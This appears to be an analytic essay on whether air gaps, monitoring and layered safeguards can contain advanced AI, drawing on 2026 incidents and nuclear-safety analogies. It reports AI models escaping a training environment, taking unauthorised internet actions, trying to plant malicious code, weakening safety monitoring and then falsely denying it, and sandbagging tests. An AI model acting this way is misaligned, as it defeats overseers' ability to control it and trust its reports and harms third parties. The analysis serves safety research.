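Broader evidence suggests that capability estimates are going out of date faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR finding, based on data from Anthropic, that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a developer built an air gap and its review procedures with enough margin for 12 months of progress at the old rate, that margin would last six months at twice the rate, or between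 four and nine months across the plausible range.

Writing and checking the estimate takes up part of that time. Anthropic's August risk report covered models up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks that delay now matters. METR published its review of the report's misalignment section on 20 October, 97 days after the cutoff, which is just over half of a six-month margin.

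### Abilities that tests do not reveal

Tests may understate what a system can do, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, would make sandbagging easier. In its March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR expressed concern that evaluation awareness was weakening the test results.

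Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists several ways this could be wrong. The models' covert abilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes, evaluation awareness might be more common, and relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

A short calculation shows why more testing isn't a complete answer. Suppose that developers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model can defeat their barrier. They have a test that detects the ability 95 per cent of the time if the model tries, and never gives a false alarm. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability falls to

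(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2 per cent.

After a second, independent failure it is about 0.06 per cent, and further tests bring it as close to zero as the developers like. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model with the ability would hide it every time. However often they repeat the test, the chance can't fall below

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 per cent.

The figures are invented, but any real chance that the model consistently hides its abilities creates a similar floor. Developers can lower it only by making those abilities harder to hide or by finding evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

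If an AI has hidden its abilities, its makers may have designed the air gap's review procedures, the shielding and the monitoring to suit the weaker system they saw, so one deception could make all three fail together. Hiding abilities on purpose also requires a motive, which developers would have to look for separately.

### Whether people can act in time

One advantage of an air gap or a cage is that it needs no quick reactions while it is intact. Once it fails, the outcome depends on how soon somebody notices and can stop the AI. Any response will probably come too late if the harm consists of one short message, but the length of the delay matters a great deal if the harm grows. For example, something that doubles every 20 minutes grows by about 2 per cent in 35 seconds and about 300-fold in two and three-quarter hours.

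OpenAI had a delay of roughly that length on 20 September, when one of its research models, trying to answer a research question, got past the restrictions on its training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a person acknowledged the alert three minutes after it came, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

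Detection took half the time allowed under the targets OpenAI had set in August, but stopping the run took about five times as long as its target. OpenAI's estimate of its monitoring was sound, but it had badly overestimated its ability to act on an alert. Testers can measure detection and shutdown separately, and fast detection is of limited use if the shutdown mechanism doesn't work.

The incident also happened about a month after OpenAI announced stronger barriers in response to the one in July. OpenAI had revised its estimate after that failure, but the new estimate was still too optimistic. The consequences were small this time because the access was limited and the model was only looking for help with a question.

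OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its November account. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026, Associated Press) reported that the company had said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. TechSpot adds that OpenAI will not resume training the model involved and plans a new run instead.

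The two OpenAI incidents weaken the case for relying on isolation as companies practise it now. They give less support to the claim that isolation must fail against any capable AI, because some of the faults were ordinary ones engineers know how to fix, such as incomplete monitoring and a shutdown that didn't run. More incidents after such fixes would support that claim more strongly.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

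In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the previous rating was "very low". On 20 October, METR published a response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk had been low as of July. Its main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards, which correspond to the fallbacks in the debate over air gaps, and to the training meant to align the models with their makers' aims, which corresponds to the first-line design. Safety therefore depended mainly on the AI being too weak to cause a catastrophe, which is the kind of assumption Yudkowsky doesn't want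 safety to depend on.

The reviewers had serious doubts about the rest of the argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

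Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The terms of the review gave them less access than Anthropic has since promised evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. METR says it made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not alter its conclusions.

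METR's agreement is only as reliable as its view of the models' capabilities. In June, METR could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5, one of the main models in the August report, even with its hardest tasks. METR had other reasons to think the model was limited, including the model's mistakes on difficult instructions and its place on the general trend. These are reasonable grounds for a best guess, but they would be weak support for the kind of safety case that nuclear engineers write.

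Two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic used as an early warning of automated research. If a developer's models can cross its warning threshold without the developer being sure they have, it can't rely on that threshold to decide when to strengthen an air gap.

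### Putting estimates to the test

Developers could learn much more about how reliable their capability estimates are by writing them down before testing and scoring them afterwards. Before testing each new model, a developer would set a limit for each important task that it was 95 per cent sure the model's performance would not exceed. Independent testers would then try hard to get the model past those limits. If the developer's confidence was justified, the model would exceed about one in 20 of them.

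Ten independent forecasts would be enough to expose serious overconfidence. A developer whose limits really were 95 per cent reliable would see three or more of the ten broken only about 1 per cent of the time. But it would take 59 forecasts in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the limits fail less than one time in 20. Those forecasts would have to cover many models, not just many tasks for one model, because a single mistake about that model could affect every forecast. The results for older models might also be weak evidence about newer ones.

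Outsiders would also need to see the evidence. METR had extensive access to private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a legitimate commercial and perhaps safety concern, but the removal leaves readers unable to check the conclusion. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain how to combine it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. On that view, publishing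 the evidence has to come before auditing, because auditors don't yet have an agreed standard to apply.

Different tests would suit the other assumptions. To test whether evaluators can find hidden abilities, one team could train a model to conceal a particular skill and ask a second team to find it. Success would be encouraging, though a model that had learned to hide something on its own might do it differently. Unannounced drills, which would have been a safer way for OpenAI to learn what it learned on 20 September, could measure how long staff take to stop a job and what they do when the automatic shutdown fails.

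The list of channels is the hardest to check because, as Yudkowsky argued, no number of tests can show that it is complete. Developers can only inspect again whenever the building, the equipment or the AI changes, and consider how often the last few inspections found a new channel.

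## Whether anyone can show that a system does not want to escape

Developers who can't firmly limit a system's abilities might hope to rely on its motives instead, since an AI that doesn't want to get out would be safe even behind a weak air gap. Yudkowsky's advice to work on design first and barriers afterwards aims at such an AI, but it helps only if somebody can build one and check that they have. He admitted that nobody knew how to meet the requirements even for a shutdown button. Checking is a separate problem, and companies face it whether or not they follow his advice, because they must eventually decide whether to let a trained model out of isolation.

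### What good behaviour in isolation can mean

Suppose the software-writing AI has spent six months behind its air gap without trying to get past it. It may not want outside access, it may want access but have no way to get it, or it may be waiting for a better opportunity, such as its developers trusting it enough to connect it themselves.

Six months without an escape attempt do little to distinguish between these explanations. The earlier inequality implies that an AI tries to get out only if its chance of success is above a threshold that depends on its goals. A good air gap keeps that chance close to zero, which is below the threshold for almost any goals, so an AI with bad motives will stay put just as one with good motives does. Developers therefore learn less about what the AI wants as they improve its isolation.

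Tests can reveal more if they give the AI an apparent opportunity to escape. Suppose, for illustration, that developers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a system would try to escape, and a 50 per cent chance that testing would reveal it if so. Out of 100 such systems, 20 would try to escape, and testing would expose ten of them. The other ten would pass, along with the 80 that have no interest in escaping. Of the 90 systems that passed, ten, or about 11 per cent, would still try to escape.

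In general, if *q* is the chance before testing that the system would seek access, and *d* is the chance that testing would reveal it, the chance that remains after a clean test is

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

After a clean test, the chance stays at 20 per cent if *d* is zero and falls to 2.4 per cent if *d* is 90 per cent. The result depends largely on *d*, but developers have little idea what it is because they have no systems already known to want access on which to try their tests.

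A test can miss a bad motive because the AI couldn't act on it or because it chose not to, and the remedies for these two problems conflict. To make sure the AI is able to act, testers should give it an easy opportunity. But an easy opportunity looks like a trap, which gives a patient AI a reason to leave it alone.

### What AI systems did in 2026

The most detailed public figures come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it ran AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out many steps on their own, on two hacking challenges. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 122 attempts, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). All 19 came from ten of the attempts, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026).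 Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The agents targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that somebody else maintained. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm.

Ten attempts out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but that rate is a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, because AISI wanted to find out what the models could do. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had turned off some of their safety filters. Out-Law, a legal news service, adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

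The agents didn't escape from anything, since AISI had given them internet access. The tests are closer to Yudkowsky's random Tuesday, on which an AI finds itself online. By the standard of his whitelist, the missing instructions do little to excuse the agents' behavior.

AISI and Anthropic then each investigated the models' behaviour. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is that training has improved, and the other is that the newer models noticed they were being tested. In the formula, better training would lower *q*, but noticing the test would lower *d* and make the newer models' better results weaker evidence than the older results.

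OpenAI has published more cases but fewer figures. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covers a batch that the company released on 16 September. By 16 October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. (AISI also counted 19 actions, but this is a coincidence.) The total doesn't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because it doesn't come with the number of tasks they completed without trouble. Fried and Sabin mention a new internal process for reporting safety problems, so the total may have grown partly because the company was looking harder.

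On 20 October, OpenAI described two further cases that bear more directly on fallbacks. Agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no explanation it found satisfactory.

Alignment tests sometimes stop a release. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of company standards in such tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A failure like this is much easier to interpret than a pass. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but outsiders can't tell from its release whether it has better motives than its predecessor or is just better at passing tests.

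Developers can also look for evidence in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A model waiting for a chance to escape might say so there, or might remark that the task looks like a test. But this evidence is becoming harder to use. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, refer to a drop in how well people can monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models. They write that one of them had worked on finding the cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls the situation alarming, though he adds that leaked details had briefly made it look worse than it was. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, developers will have to infer motives mostly from behaviour, which is ambiguous.

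### Persistence and the wish to escape

An AI might cross a barrier because it wants to be outside, or because the barrier is in the way of a task it is trying to finish. The 2026 cases look more like the second. AISI's agents were trying to complete their challenges when they took the unauthorised actions, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, although AISI also saw signs of possible deception. The OpenAI model that got online in September was looking for help with a research question.

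One way to tell the difference is to see what makes the AI stop. Suppose the software-writing AI goes online to find the documentation for a programming library. If it is merely persistent, it should stop once it has the documentation, and it shouldn't go online at all if its developers have already put a copy on its machine. An AI that wanted to escape would keep looking for a way out even when its task didn't require one, and it would have more reason to hide what it was doing.

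Clearer limits might fix over-persistence, and so might training that rewards a model for reporting that it can't finish a task. Both would do much less about a lasting goal that the developers never intended and don't know about.

Yudkowsky would probably find the distinction less comforting than OpenAI does. His coffee-fetching AI resists being switched off only because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Over-persistence is an early form of the same behaviour, and a more capable AI with the same habit would find more ways around obstacles. But a merely persistent AI is likely to act when its task gets difficult rather than wait months for the right moment, so monitoring has a better chance of catching it. The false denial is therefore the most troubling detail in OpenAI's October account, because it could be a sign of concealment. However, a model that has learned to give reassuring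 reports might also produce a false denial without any plan.

An attempt to get out is therefore ambiguous as well. Suppose that, of the 80 systems in the earlier example that did not want to get out, 24 would cross the barrier during testing anyway because their tasks were hard. The tests would now catch 34 systems, of which only ten wanted to get out. Developers who saw a system cross the barrier would know that something was wrong with it but not what, because the chance that it wanted to get out would have risen only from 20 per cent to 29 per cent.

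Whether an air gap blocks a message doesn't depend on why the AI sent it, and a company whose systems an agent has broken into is no better off if the agent was only trying to finish its work. Developers deciding how strong to make a barrier mainly need to know how often and how skilfully an AI will test it. The AI's motives matter more when developers decide whether they can ever remove the barrier.

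Persistence also makes attempts more frequent. OpenAI observes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that models built to work for long periods have more opportunities to do something unwanted. During limited internal use of one such model, it saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed and suspended access.

A short test can miss unauthorised behaviour even if the model isn't hiding anything. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of doing something unauthorised at each step, a ten-step test will expose it about 1 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 steps of real work, the chance of at least one unauthorised action is 63 per cent.

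### What each side makes of the evidence

People who put design first can say that nobody has built the first line of defence yet. Companies trained these models to get good results and then tried to correct their behaviour, rather than designing an AI that has no interest in outside access. On this view, the incidents are evidence against current methods but not much evidence about what a sound design could achieve, and developers should work on motives before going further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls alignment the core problem of AI research, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, among other things, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

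Supporters of isolation can reply that alignment, the first line of defence, can't be relied on now, whatever might be possible one day. Companies had already trained these models to behave well, and the incidents happened anyway. Anyone running a model this year needs protection that works even if its motives are bad. AISI (2026) reached this conclusion about its own tests in October, writing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. It also considered the alignment failures worth investigating in their own right.

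Both readings fit what happened in 2026, and a company can act on both, as OpenAI did when it strengthened its barriers during the same pause. Their long-term implications differ. Isolation is needed only temporarily if people can build systems with good motives and check those motives. Otherwise, it has to keep working as systems become more capable, and Bostrom and Armstrong think it won't. Somebody who accepts both their argument and the more pessimistic reading of the incidents has a strong reason not to build the more capable systems at all.

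### Safety cases from motives and from inability

A developer can argue that a system is safe because it is unable to do serious harm, or because it wouldn't do so even if it were able. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out the first kind of argument for hacking. The developer lists the ways a model could cause serious damage, finds tasks that stand in for each, and shows that the model can't do them. *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (Apollo Research, 2024) covers the harder case of scheming, in which a system hides its real abilities and aims while pursuing goals its makers didn't intend.

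| | Argument from inability | Argument from motives |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system couldn't do the harm if it tried | The system wouldn't do the harm if it could |
| Main evidence | Failure at relevant tasks despite its best efforts | Its training, its reasoning, and its behaviour when it has a real opportunity |
| Main weakness | Hidden or unmeasured abilities | Hidden aims, or good behaviour only in tests |
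| As abilities grow | The argument expires | The argument has to carry more weight |

An inability argument is easier to check, because a task has a clear result, but it works only while the system is weak. METR relied mostly on such an argument when it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. Once a model can do the harmful tasks, its developer has to argue from the model's motives, from barriers, or from both. An argument from barriers also depends on an estimate of the system's capabilities, because it claims that the system can't get past a particular air gap.

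OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 combine these approaches. They call for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. For now, this documentation may fall short of a full safety case. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that it must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

Under the alignment part, developers have to review the training data and the way they score the model's answers, and repair training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They also have to track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response. Most of this is evidence about how they made the model, which gives them reason to expect good motives but doesn't show that the model has them. Containment and monitoring are precautions in case it lacks them.

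Somebody outside the training team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company is also to have a plan for pausing every run that depends on the argument, in case a new problem later undermines it. These are sensible protections against wishful thinking, but they work only if people feel free to object. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

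A more basic objection is that nobody knows what a good argument from motives would look like. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that people can't yet make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects decisions about safety to rest on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to continue, so that companies carry on as before, but with approval. He also warns that a rule blocking only dangerous releases would discourage companies from giving models tasks on which they might misbehave, which are the tasks that reveal most about motives.

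Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, traces the difficulty to the methods of safety engineering. Engineers usually start by defining the system's boundary and operating conditions, and they concentrate on its intended use and leave out use by an adversary. These steps make sense for a train, but an AI that might seek outside access could act beyond the boundary and change its operating conditions, and the adversary might be the AI itself. Operating conditions matter even if the AI never escapes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to a given context, so an argument that holds for sealed training computers may not hold once staff connect the model to the company's network.

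### Evidence that would change minds

The most useful number to measure is *d*, the chance that testing would reveal a wish for access. The two-team exercise for hidden abilities could be adapted for this. The first team would train some models to want a connection and mix them with ordinary ones. If the second team found 18 out of 20 of the trained models without wrongly flagging any ordinary ones, *d* would be about 90 per cent for deliberately trained motives, and a clean test would be much stronger evidence than in the example above. For motives that arose by accident, *d* would probably be lower.

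Researchers may also be able to settle the dispute over why newer models behave better. They could compare how a model acts when it takes a task to be real with how it acts when it suspects a test. If it behaved equally well in both cases, that would favour the view that training improved its behaviour. A large difference would mean developers should discount many of their existing results.

Supporters of isolation would have more reason to trust design if developers could explain misbehaviour well enough to predict it. OpenAI's guidelines call for experiments that trace a serious failure to its cause in training, for example by removing one ingredient to see whether the failure disappears. It would be strong evidence if researchers repeatedly predicted which change would remove a fault, and in which new situations the fault would otherwise appear, and kept being right as models became more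 capable. Patching each fault after it appears is much weaker evidence, because the model may then misbehave in a similar way that the patch doesn't cover.

Companies could also publish how many tasks their agents complete alongside the number of incidents. If an agent completed three million representative tasks without one unauthorised action, its developer could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in a million. That would be good evidence against over-persistence, but much weaker evidence against an AI that was waiting for a chance to escape, since such an AI would produce the same clean record until the chance came.

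Evidence could also point the other way. Most published cases so far involve agents that went too far in pursuing a task. If an AI repeatedly sought outside access when its task gave it no reason to, and tried to hide this from its developers, excessive persistence would no longer be a plausible explanation. If the same faults kept returning in new forms after years of serious work on their causes, people who put design first would have to consider that current training methods may never produce the AI they have in mind.

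## Whether a second layer makes the whole safer

Developers who can't be sure of a system's abilities or motives may still hope that two doubtful protections will together make a good one. One of the core principles in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is to stack protections "to create safety through redundancy". How much safety this creates depends on how often the layers fail together.

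For an AI to cause harm, its first-line design has to fail, and then the fallback has to fail too. In symbols,

P(harm) = P(design fails) × P(fallback fails | design has failed),

where the upright bar means "given that". If the design has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the air gap fails to hold a badly designed AI 20 per cent of the time, the chance of harm is 2 per cent. The air gap removes four-fifths of the risk. (These figures are illustrative, as are those in the other worked examples below.)

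The second factor, the fallback's chance of failing, applies only when the design has already failed, and whatever caused that failure may also weaken the air gap. Suppose the developers have underestimated the software-writing AI. Their alignment tests were too easy to reveal that it would seek outside access, and the engineers who review its programs are looking for cruder tricks than it would use. If the design has a 10 per cent chance of failing and this mistake raises the fallback's chance of failing to 90 per cent, the chance of harm is 9 per cent, and the air gap removes only a tenth of the risk.

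Most developers would probably face a mixture of causes. If half of all design failures came from underestimated ability and the rest had nothing to do with the air gap, the fallback would fail in 55 per cent of all design failures, and the chance of harm would be 5.5 per cent. A developer therefore needs to know why designs fail as well as how often.

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because of a common-cause failure. A rubber seal in a joint of one of its booster rockets leaked after a cold night. The joint had a backup seal, but the cold had stiffened both.

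### False comfort

An air gap can also make the design itself more likely to fail, if the people working on the AI relax because of it. Yudkowsky has this in mind when he complains that barriers distract designers. In the example, the chance of harm is 10 per cent without an air gap and 0.2 × *q* with one, where *q* is the new chance that the design fails. The air gap would therefore do more harm than good only if *q* rose above 50 per cent, and the designers would have to become extraordinarily careless for that to happen.

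If the fallback fails 90 per cent of the time, the benefit is gone once *q* reaches 10 / 0.9, or about 11 per cent. Someone should notice if half of all designs were failing, but telling a failure rate of 11 per cent from one of 10 per cent would take records of many thousands of systems, and no developer has built that many. A weak fallback therefore removes little risk, and a very slight loss of care is enough to cancel that benefit.

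There is little evidence about how AI developers respond to having a barrier. In August 2026, OpenAI strengthened its barriers and also demanded more of its models. It began to ask for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and to train models to be more honest about what they had done and what they couldn't do. But the company had just seen a barrier fail, so it had no reason to feel comfortable. A better test would be how a developer behaves after using an air gap for several years without an incident.

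### Which failures the layers share

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines to what extent different alignment techniques fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai point out that ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion if their failures were independent, but as often as any single technique if they always failed together.

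They then judge, from published research and their own reasoning, whether each of seven techniques would be at risk of failing under each of seven conditions. One condition is a high "safety tax", meaning that the technique is so expensive or reduces performance so much that developers may skip it. Another is that the AI's abilities grow extremely large or jump suddenly. The AI might also learn to feign good behaviour early in training, or collude with the AIs that are supposed to check it. Narrow training, for example on insecure code, might make it behave badly in many unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging a piece of work might be no easier than doing it. Finally, good behaviour learned in training might not carry over to new situations.

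| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal patterns behind a behaviour | 2 |
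| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | 2 |

The first three techniques in the table are the cheapest and fit most easily into companies' existing training. They also share five of the seven failure conditions, so combining all three gives much less protection than three independent layers would. Dung and Mai think that relying on these three alone carries high risk. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only condition that clearly defeats both is a failure to carry over to new situations. That condition defeats six of the seven techniques. Scientist AI is the exception, but it has a high safety tax, which Dung and Mai doubt that competing companies would accept. They suggest that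 a publicly funded project might.

They call their analysis exploratory and uncertain, and it is inconsistent in places. For instance, they warn in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as prone to neither. Counting the conditions under which a technique fails also doesn't give the probability that it will fail. A technique with two such conditions could fail more often than one with five if those two are common.

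Dung and Mai leave out isolation and monitoring, but they consider such measures promising as extra layers because they work so differently from training methods. Applying their seven conditions to an air gap supports this. An air gap doesn't depend on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, or on whether narrow training has made the AI malicious. But it has a high cost and works less well if the AI's abilities jump, and a deceptive AI can defeat it by behaving well enough to persuade its makers to connect it. So an air gap shares some weaknesses with the training methods, but probably fewer than the common methods share with one another.

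A mediocre air gap can reduce risk more than a good second training method if the two training methods tend to fail together. If the second method fails in 90 per cent of the cases in which the first has failed, it lowers a 10 per cent risk to 9 per cent. An air gap that fails 40 per cent of the time, whatever went wrong with the training, lowers the same risk to 4 per cent.

### The record of reactor containment

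Yudkowsky compares an air gap to the containment shell of a nuclear reactor. When part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the containment building held. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effects on health. Memorial University's *Radiation Exposure & Dosimetry at Three Mile Island Accident* quotes the commission's estimate that about two million people received an average extra dose of roughly one millirem, compared with about six from a chest X-ray.

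The authorities didn't know at first that the core had melted. The building still worked, because it didn't depend on anyone understanding the accident. An air gap has the same advantage when an AI's design has failed in a way its makers haven't noticed.

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no containment building like the one at Three Mile Island. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* cites research that traces the accident to human failures in both the reactor's design and its operation. The design failed with no full second layer behind it, which is a good argument for having one, but the accident can't show that a containment building would have withstood that explosion.

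At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed disabled all but one of its emergency generators. Three reactors overheated and melted down. Their containments leaked, and hydrogen from the reactors blew apart some of the buildings around them. The loss of power was a common cause of failure in both layers, because it stopped the cooling that protected the cores and left the staff without most of their means of relieving pressure and heat in the containments. Even so, Japan's regulator estimated soon afterwards that the release was about a tenth of Chernobyl's. The formula treats a fallback as either holding or failing, but a leaking barrier can still prevent much of the harm.

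Three accidents are far too few to give a failure rate. Only two of them tested a containment, which held in one and leaked in the other. The three reactors that leaked hardly count as separate trials because the same wave hit them all.

The analogy is still limited because a reactor core does not search for weaknesses. As a rough illustration, suppose a barrier has 50 possible weak points, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being flawed. A hazard that strikes one point at random has a 1 per cent chance of getting through. An opponent that can examine all 50 has about a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of getting through the same barrier. A containment's record against molten fuel is therefore weak evidence of how well an air gap would hold a capable AI that is trying to get out.

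Nuclear plants face terrorists and thieves who search for weaknesses, so their security is a closer parallel to containing advanced AI than their containment structures are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that defenders also have to fight complacency, because the events they guard against almost never happen.

American regulators prepare for such opponents by defining a "design basis threat", the number and skill of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. For AI, the counterpart is an estimate of the model's capabilities. Bunn calls the choice of threat inevitably political, because a larger threat means higher costs for the operators. The threat regulators set for power plants in 2003 was secret, but it was reportedly far smaller than the group that attacked on 11 September 2001. An AI company has a similar conflict of interest if it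 both estimates its model's abilities and pays for the barrier.

### How extra protection can backfire

After those attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards around American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

An added part can bring down the whole system. Extra aircraft engines make it less likely that every engine will stop, but each might also catch fire and destroy the plane. If each engine has a 1 per cent chance of stopping and a 0.02 per cent chance of catching fire, and the plane can fly on any one of them, then a plane with one engine has about a 1 per cent chance of crashing. A second engine lowers that to 0.05 per cent, but a third raises it to 0.06 per cent, because almost all the remaining risk comes from fire. Adding guards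 carries a similar risk, since any of them might be working for the attackers.

In an AI laboratory, every program that checks a model's output is one more program that the output can affect. OpenAI evidently takes this risk seriously, since its rules for stronger isolation now cover software that a model's output could compromise. Adding people who can open the air gap or administer the monitoring creates the same trade-off.

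Sagan's second reason, social shirking, is that people make less effort if they think somebody else will catch the problem. An engineer may skim a program because a monitoring model has already approved it. His third, overcompensation, is that people who feel safer take bigger risks. A laboratory might use its new barrier as a reason to train a more dangerous model.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three effects in a simple security system. Its administrators hire more guards whenever security seems too low, but their capacity to vet guards stays fixed. Infiltrators slip in, security falls, and the administrators hire again. In the simulation, only the insider problem made security worse overall. Shirking wasted effort and aggravated the insider problem, while overcompensation left the system easy for an insider to upset. The simulation assumes Sagan's mechanisms, so it shows that they could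 produce the result he feared, but not how strong they are in real life.

Bunn, replying to Sagan, shows how much depends on the strength of the shirking effect. In Sagan's example, a single guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's chance by 0.85 or 0.95 for each guard added. If guards fail independently and an attack succeeds only when all of them fail, the force's chance of stopping it is as follows.

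| Guards | Subtract 15 points per new guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a sixth guard makes the guards useless under one assumption and makes almost no difference under the others. Bunn thinks multiplication is more plausible, since many sites use large forces and their managers evidently don't find that the guards become useless. No public data were available to settle the matter. He adds that larger forces can help in ways Sagan left out. A site with more guards can require two people to be present for any critical task, and one traitor among 20 guards matters much less than one among five.

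A second layer helped in all three columns. In the columns where extra layers caused problems, the problems began only with later layers. Sagan's argument is therefore a stronger objection to adding many similar checks than to adding an air gap to a laboratory that has none. Bunn suggests measuring the effect with mock attacks, and an AI company could do the same by testing its barriers with different numbers of reviewers and monitoring models.

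Safety engineers also warn more generally that an added layer can itself cause an accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a near-disaster in 1966 at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The paper ranks redundancy and protective systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe. It is usually better to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, or to simplify the system so that one fault can't spread.

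This is close to Yudkowsky's order of priorities, and it comes from people with long experience of real accidents. It also has the same gap, since nobody yet knows what the harmless material would be for a very capable AI. Dulac and colleagues don't reject fallbacks, either. Ship designers can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every cause of sinking, and Yudkowsky's red lever is the same kind of fallback.

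### Whether protection only postpones a worse failure

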